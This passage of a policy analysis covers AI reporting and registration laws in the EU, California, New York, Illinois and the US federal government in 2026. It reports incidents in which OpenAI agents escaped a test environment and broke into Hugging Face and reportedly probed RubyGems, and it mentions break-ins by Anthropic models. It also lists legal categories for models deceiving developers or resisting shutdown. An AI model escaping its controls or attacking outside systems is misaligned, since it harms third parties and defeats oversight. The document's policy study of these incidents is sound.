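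Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But on July 31, just after Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

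The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The attack was public before OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind it. Members of parliament may well have learned of OpenAI's part from its blog while a few officials already knew. The official did not say how much earlier the Commission had heard, and a call the evening before publication would be consistent with what he said. Either way, the information came from the company after the event, so Benifei was right that the EU had not discovered the incident itself.

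A compute notice could not have revealed the break-in. The provider sends the notice when it plans a training run or crosses the threshold, but the break-in happened during a test of models that already existed. The notice contains an estimate of training operations and an explanation of the method, but not where the company tests its models or what they can reach from there. Testing does not count toward the compute total. At most, the AI Office could have learned from a notice that OpenAI had models in the systemic-risk class, which was already well known.

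A longer questionnaire would have helped only a little. The agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. If officials had asked OpenAI in June to describe its test environment, the company could have honestly answered that it was closed. Somebody would have had to inspect the environment itself to find the flaw in advance, and the Commission had no power to enforce such an inspection until August 2.

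Such an event fits a different EU duty, the duty to report serious incidents, which Article 55 imposes on the same providers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. Compute matters indirectly, because it helps determine which companies have to report incidents.

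Incidents can also go unreported because the company must first notice what its agents did and consider it serious. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

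The Act may also not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, specialists think this exemption covers the break-ins, while a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

The duty to notify gives some support to the Commission's position. Article 52 requires a provider to give notice as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which normally happens before training is complete and long before release. If the Act did not apply to anything before release, this part of the rule would have almost no effect. But this argument shows only that some duties can begin early. A court could accept that a provider must give notice of a large training run and still hold that the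 Act does not govern the tests it later carries out before release.

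## Filing and registration duties in US state laws, 2024 to 2026

Besides its checks on cloud customers, California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the models it covered. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the largest developers would have had to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", and would have faced clearer legal liability for harm. Stein and Harris (2025) note in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that this liability would have applied only to mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but filing was a small part of the bill.

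Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Stein and Harris quote his view that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science.

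Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers had supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a better approach. Stein and Harris compared this request to tobacco and oil companies' use of research to delay regulation, and complained that the group's June 2025 report hardly dealt with liability.

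Newsom signed the successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised, dropped the condition that training cost over $100 million, and reserved the heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Since he signed a bill with the same threshold, the burden on developers was probably a more important reason for the veto. This fits Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure of risk should trigger only light duties.

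The lighter bill still drew opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which said the bill would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms".

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California State Assembly stressed in an analysis that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures, so each company in effect decides what its own safety duties are.

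### What developers file in California

Under SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, developers file with the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its online portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of certain risk assessments, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Any developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The National Law Review lists what counts:

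- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round safety controls.

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, this report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES.

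The other filing applies only to large developers. Every three months they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The clause does not specify how long or detailed the summary must be.

These summaries could fill a gap in the EU rules, under which a company that trains a large model and never sells it may not have to notify anyone. A California developer that uses such a model in-house for a year could have to file four summaries about it. But this duty applies only once the model exists, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state that it plans a training run, has started one or has passed 10^26 operations.

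### New York's register of developers

New York comes closest to a true registration duty. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's.

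From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. It files with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give:

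- the developer's name and every other name it does business under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its owners;
- the names and contact details of three people who can answer official inquiries.

A privately held company must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. Many large public companies have no such owner, so the register could include less about Google's ownership than about a private start-up's.

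The entry contains nothing about models and covers only part of the first of the ten fields proposed in *AI Model Registries*, the company's identity and contact details. Whether a company must register depends on how much compute it used, but it does not have to state the amount. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would stay in their files unless an official asked for it.

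Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. Starting a new training run does not change any of the required information. Suppose a registered company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations from April 5 to July 9, 2027, uses the model internally from July 19 and releases it on October 12. Under the department's current guidance, risk summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The July summary need not mention the new model, and the next is due on October 30, eighteen days after release. By then the company must have published a transparency report, so officials might first learn of the model when the public does.

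Under the quarterly schedule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024, the company would have reported the same run by January 15, eleven weeks before it began.

Registration gives slightly more warning about a newcomer. The law treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that will exceed the threshold. A large company training its first such model in New York would therefore have to register before it had a finished product. If it trained the model in Texas, it could wait until it offered the model in New York. A start-up with billions in investment but less than $500 million in revenue would not have to register.

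DIGIT may be able to ask for more without a new law. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", in whatever form the office prescribes. That could let the office ask about training compute, or perhaps about planned runs, although a developer could argue that the rest of the section limits the statement to corporate details.

### Fees and penalties

Registration itself is cheap to prepare, but large developers must pay for the act's administration in proportionate shares. New York's budget includes $10.4 million for carrying out the act, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. If ten companies registered and divided that sum equally, each would pay

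$10.4 million ÷ 10 = $1.04 million.

This is about fifteen times the rough cost of BIS's proposed quarterly reports, which is $67,000 a year. The actual charge could be quite different, because the money also covers the initial work on computer systems, and neither the number of payers nor the formula for dividing the total among them is public. But the fee could easily exceed a company's cost of filling in the form, which is unusual for a reporting duty.

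A company that fails to register, or does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. This is less than the fee in the example above, but the company also owes the unpaid fees. If a large developer fails to report an incident or follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

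Like the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, New York's act makes registration a condition of operating. But it puts no duty on customers, and its daily penalty is a much weaker threat than removal from the market. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

### Registration begins

Hochul announced in September 2026 that registration would begin in November. She also named Marc Gilman deputy director for the act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The portal opened on November 10, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and companies had until January 1, 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a unit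 to enforce AI laws.

The number of companies that had registered in New York by December 2026 is uncertain because the state had published no count. Under the act, companies did not have to register before January 1, 2027, when DIGIT must also start publishing a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. Incident reports and risk summaries were not yet compulsory either, so filings from 2026 cannot show how well the system works.

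Once DIGIT publishes the list, outsiders will be able to check it for missing companies, much as they could check a published EU list for missing models. But companies don't have to tell New York about all their models, so the list won't show whether they have.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Registration begins on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

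The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text that predates the governor's signature, details the filings. Its registration section closely follows New York's, including the questions about owners and the penalty of $1,000 a day, but requires developers to renew every year. Developers file with the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law includes the incident reports and risk summaries.

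| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Critical incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
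| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Quarterly, or another agreed schedule | Every three months, or another agreed schedule |
| Audit report | Not required | Not required | Redacted copy to the state |
| Notice of a planned training run | None | None | None |

The audit report will probably be the most informative of these filings. Each year, an auditor paid by the developer, but with no financial interest in it, checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety and disclosure rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and send a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials would then have a second account of the developer's practices, written by someone who had seen its unredacted documents, while officials in New York and California mostly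 have the developer's own account.

Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal rule in place of the state's if the state designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal rule that only required developers to notify the government of training runs would therefore not replace the Illinois filings. The clause would matter more if the federal government's efforts to pre-empt state AI laws led to a national system.

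### The first year of filings in California

Of the three states, only California has had a full year of compulsory filing, and it has disclosed very little about what it received. On its page, Cal OES gives filing instructions but not the number of incident reports or summaries. The office's first annual report on critical incidents is due from January 1, 2027, so there was no official account of the first year by December 2026.

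That report may not reveal much. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Cal OES must combine and anonymise the information about critical incidents, and the attorney general must report separately on what employees have disclosed. Neither has to cover the quarterly risk summaries. These are the only regular filings from which officials could learn how companies use unreleased models, but the public may never learn whether companies filed them on time or included anything useful.

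OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is a reasonable reading of the definition, since there is no sign that the attack killed or injured anyone or did anything like $1 billion in damage. The deception category might have applied, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to escape its controls.

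The result is still odd, because OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office in Brussels. It also differs from what many people thought the law did. When Newsom signed it, the Los Angeles Times described reportable incidents as including "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems", which closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

SB 1047 had a lower bar for what counted as an incident. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was harmed. The break-in might well have qualified. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have solved the problem, because it applies only to reportable incidents, and New York defines those much as California does.

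All three states let members of the public report suspected incidents. These reports could be useful, since outside researchers discovered the activity of OpenAI's agents on RubyGems. But officials need not act on them, and a researcher who finds traces of an attack may not know which company's model was responsible.

### What California proposes to change

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed. On November 18, he presented the resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16. One of the four outside experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed a national model registry in 2023. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would widen the definition of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting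 them from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

The last proposal would put a compute figure into a state filing, which none of the three laws now does. The figure would measure something other than training compute. A company might use a large share of its chips to run models that write code and design experiments, and none of that work has to count toward the 10^26 operations of a training run. The figure could help officials see how quickly a company is automating its research.

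The other recommendations are safety duties, including binding state standards, tests by licensed auditors and a power to order an immediate shutdown. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, its transparency rules had become the basis for a much stricter proposal, as opponents of registration might have predicted. But the proposal was a response to attacks that companies and journalists had made public. The governor's announcement, as carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), does not attribute the change to confidential filings.

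SB 53's supporters saw it partly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and letting people get hurt if they wait. SB 53 was supposed to ease that dilemma by having companies disclose evidence about their risks and letting government check it. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build up its ability to evaluate models.

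Several contributors have since moved to organisations directly affected by the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the registry's original proponents, now works at Anthropic. An adviser has joined OpenAI, and one of the writers is at Cal OES. These moves are a reason to look for evidence that verification works before relying on it, though they don't make the advice wrong.

California passed two bills on AI auditing in 2026. One set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other created a state registry that covers AI auditors but not the companies that train models.

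The November recommendations would involve these auditors throughout a model's development. The auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. An auditor required to test a model during training would know about the run, so the state could learn of it without a separate duty to notify. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

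## US federal policy in 2026 and model review without a compute trigger

While California, New York and Illinois were adding filing duties, no AI-specific federal law required developers to file similar reports. The news outlet CNA explained in September 2026 that developers had no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that had not yet caused concrete harm. Instead of the revoked reporting scheme, the federal government relied on voluntary tests of models close to release.

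### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind these tests on June 2, 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

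In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

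The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft of the order had asked for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that such a long review would slow down their products. By contrast, the quarterly notices that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 could not have delayed a release.

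The order also provides that this section does not authorize a compulsory licence or permit. But it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the government used one of them against Anthropic that summer.

### What officials can and cannot see

| | BIS's proposed rule of 2024 | Framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Result on a classified cyber benchmark |
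| Planned training runs | Notice up to six months ahead | Only if the developer mentions them |
| Clusters | Notice of purchases | None |
| The model itself | No access | Up to 30 days of access |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Access to the model now lets officials repeat a company's tests instead of relying on its results. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming, so officials may also learn more than the order mentions.

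However, this information comes late. For a training run planned for August 12 to mid-September, as in the earlier example, BIS would have received notice by April 15. If the developer plans to give the finished model to trusted partners on December 1, the 30-day window opens on November 1, 200 days after the BIS notice and more than six weeks after training ended. The developer can approach the government sooner but is not required to.

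Some models may never be reviewed. A company that uses a model only in-house has no release date to count back from, and a company that stays out of the framework does not have to offer its models for review. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The revoked 2023 order would have covered such a model if its training had used enough compute.

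The framework also gives officials no list of clusters. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres, which the Congressional Research Service thinks could include sharing information. Otherwise, federal attention to computing power is mostly directed abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. The department could therefore name the approved Chinese buyers, but it had no comparable list of American companies' clusters. In November, it also issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

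### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Two cases arose before the framework was ready. In one, the government used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend its frontier models, including Fable 5. Customers were already using the models, so this was not a pre-release review. They had no warning and lost access for 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, which it describes as showing advanced cyber capabilities.

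OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, and for the first two weeks only approved organisations could use it. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, complained that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could justify extending it, or what happened when it ended. She put the number of approved organisations at about 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

Both cases concerned what a model could do, and knowing how much compute was used to train it would not have settled either. However, officials might have had more time to prepare if they had known months earlier that the training runs were coming.

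The Anthropic case also raises doubts about how voluntary review is in practice. De Mooy thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its products for 19 days has a strong reason to offer its next model for review, whatever the order says about licences. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That may be an overstatement, because a developer that skips review breaks no rule in the order. The government would have to use another power to stop the developer, as it did with Anthropic.

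### Secret criteria

An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for its release, but the White House had still not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not.

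A company that knows the criteria can test for them during development and plan its release date around a review. A company that doesn't may release a model without realising that officials would have wanted to see it. Secrecy is most dangerous with developers that publish their weights, because no later order can recall the weights, and these developers seem to have been told the least.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published set of hacking tasks would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about and how far it can measure them. Developers could also train a model to fail the chosen tasks while leaving its other abilities intact, or the answers could end up in training data and make the scores meaningless. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

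She argues that this does not justify hiding the rest. US export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI rule could likewise name the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it. A developer that disagreed with a decision would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

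De Mooy repeats the usual criticisms of compute as a trigger, which do not apply to a capability test. But she also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review, and a test of the finished model comes too late for that. She proposes a public screen based on compute or capabilities, backed by secret tests, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024. The framework includes secret tests but, as far as outsiders can tell, no public screen.

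Outsiders cannot judge the tests by their results either. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent director in November, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer would prefer a capable testing body to a weak one.

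### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. On December 3 they met officials and agreed on dates for carrying it out, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- by December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce internal controls;
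- by January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are in place, and an independent committee of the board aims to have met to review compliance.

The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's break-ins. None of the listed steps involves telling the government about a training run, a cluster or a test result. An external auditor might well learn of a planned run, but the White House did not say that auditors would pass on anything they found.

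### Bills for compulsory reporting

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act two days after Trump signed the order. The draft would apply above 10^26 operations and require transparency documents, reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and checks by independent organisations, according to De Mooy and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the two representatives turned part of it into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

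The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws but would cover some companies that they miss. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A start-up that had raised billions and sold little would have to register under the bill, but not in New York. Neither the bill nor New York's law would cover a company with no product and no revenue.

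Developers would register yearly and provide much the same facts as New York requires. The penalty for operating unregistered would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Any developer above the compute threshold would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. So the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not.

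The reporting section does not require notice of a planned training run or disclosure of how much compute a model took. Another clause would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models with compute below the threshold, officials would need a new law to cover them.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took a different approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for the models it covers, so it could use compute but would have to give particular weight to what a model can do. Developers would have seven days to report:

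- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, or speed up AI research;
- near misses that came to nothing only through luck.

Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of any report showing an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

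Moran's bill also tries to separate reporting from regulation. Federal, state and local governments could not use a report to regulate the developer that sent it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, and a court could still hold the company liable on evidence obtained elsewhere. These limits respond to the fear that registration leads to licensing, and would make it less risky for developers to be candid. However, an official who learned from a report that a company was careless could not use it to impose stricter rules on that company.

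| Bill | Effect on state law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Three-year limit on state AI laws | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bars new state duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced July 23; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | No override, but states could not regulate a developer using its reports | Sent to a House committee on June 25; any later progress is uncertain |

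### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, has caused more trouble for these bills than the reporting duties have. The Senate rejected one version in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would mainly have required safety plans and incident reports, did not pass.

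The Great American AI Act could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its pre-emption clause made it harmful on balance. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

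*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants a single national approach because companies struggle to follow conflicting state rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Schruers's case is weaker for frontier developers than for AI products in general, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law and these developers can afford to file three sets of forms.

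Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would displace weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so Trahan may not need his support in the House, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

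## How many models and developers the thresholds caught by 2026

California, New York and the revoked US order all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Supporters of notification duties claim that few companies will have to file and that officials will hear about the models that matter most. A higher threshold makes it more likely that few companies will have to file, but also that officials will miss some of those models.

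### Counting models and developers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave an estimate of "between zero and 15" companies, which is too vague to test either claim. Epoch AI provides better numbers by estimating the training compute of publicly announced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to count past models and forecast future ones.

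| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Their developers | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Their developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | about 12 | 2 | probably 2 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 (range 51–119) | no forecast | 24 (range 12–38) | no forecast |

The developer counts come from matching models to companies on a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. The four models of 2023 were probably GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The list has 33 models from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it, so the true total may have been as high as 55. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

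The counts for 2026 are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so there should have been a larger run by then.

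Some evidence suggests that growth slowed, and some that companies stopped publishing enough for outsiders to notice it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal estimate on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. It calculates this from the likely power of the companies' data centres, assuming three months of training at 40% utilisation, and neither company has confirmed the figure.

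The claim of a low burden is well supported, at least for notices. Kumar and Manning's middle forecasts imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, which is less than one notice a week worldwide. Their highest forecasts imply about two a week in 2028. The EU would receive fewer from original developers, because some of these models are available only in China, but perhaps more from companies that modify other developers' models. A small office could read all of these notices. The assessments and incident reports the EU requires at the same threshold take far more work, and Kumar and Manning's warning about strain on regulators applies mainly to those.

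### Grok-3 and the US order

No model released before President Trump revoked the US order on January 20, 2025 had crossed its threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI describes Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the threshold. It estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is one of the more reliable estimates on its list. Even if that estimate were three times too high, Grok-3 would still have used about 1.5 × 10^26.

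The statement is probably false of training runs. In its forecast, Epoch AI takes 100 days as the typical length of the largest runs, partly because of Grok-3. Suppose that the run lasted that long and ended as late as February 28. It would then have started on November 20, 2024. At a steady speed it would have passed 10^26 after

100 × (1 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 22 days,

or around December 12. The speed was probably not steady, since xAI was expanding its Colossus cluster at the time. If it doubled halfway through, the run would have passed the threshold around December 23. To be still below it on January 20, xAI would have had to do 78% of the work in the last 39 days.

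The order required companies to report current and planned training, so this run very likely fell under it for weeks before the revocation. BIS may have known about the run, but it sent its only known survey in January 2024 and has not disclosed the recipients. If the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 had been in force, xAI would have had to list the run by October 15. The count of released models therefore makes the order look further ahead of the industry than it was, because the order ended just as its main threshold began to matter.

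### What a fixed threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Epoch AI notes that estimates of this gain range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over the three years from October 2023 to October 2026, a model equivalent to one that had used 10^26 FLOP would need between

10^26 ÷ 5.3^3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^23 and 10^26 ÷ 1.8^3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

At the slower rate the newer model still exceeds the EU threshold, but at the faster rate it is far below both thresholds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives OLMo 3.1 Think as an example of how much careful data preparation can do. The model has 32 billion parameters, almost 90 times fewer than Grok 4, but matches it on several benchmarks.

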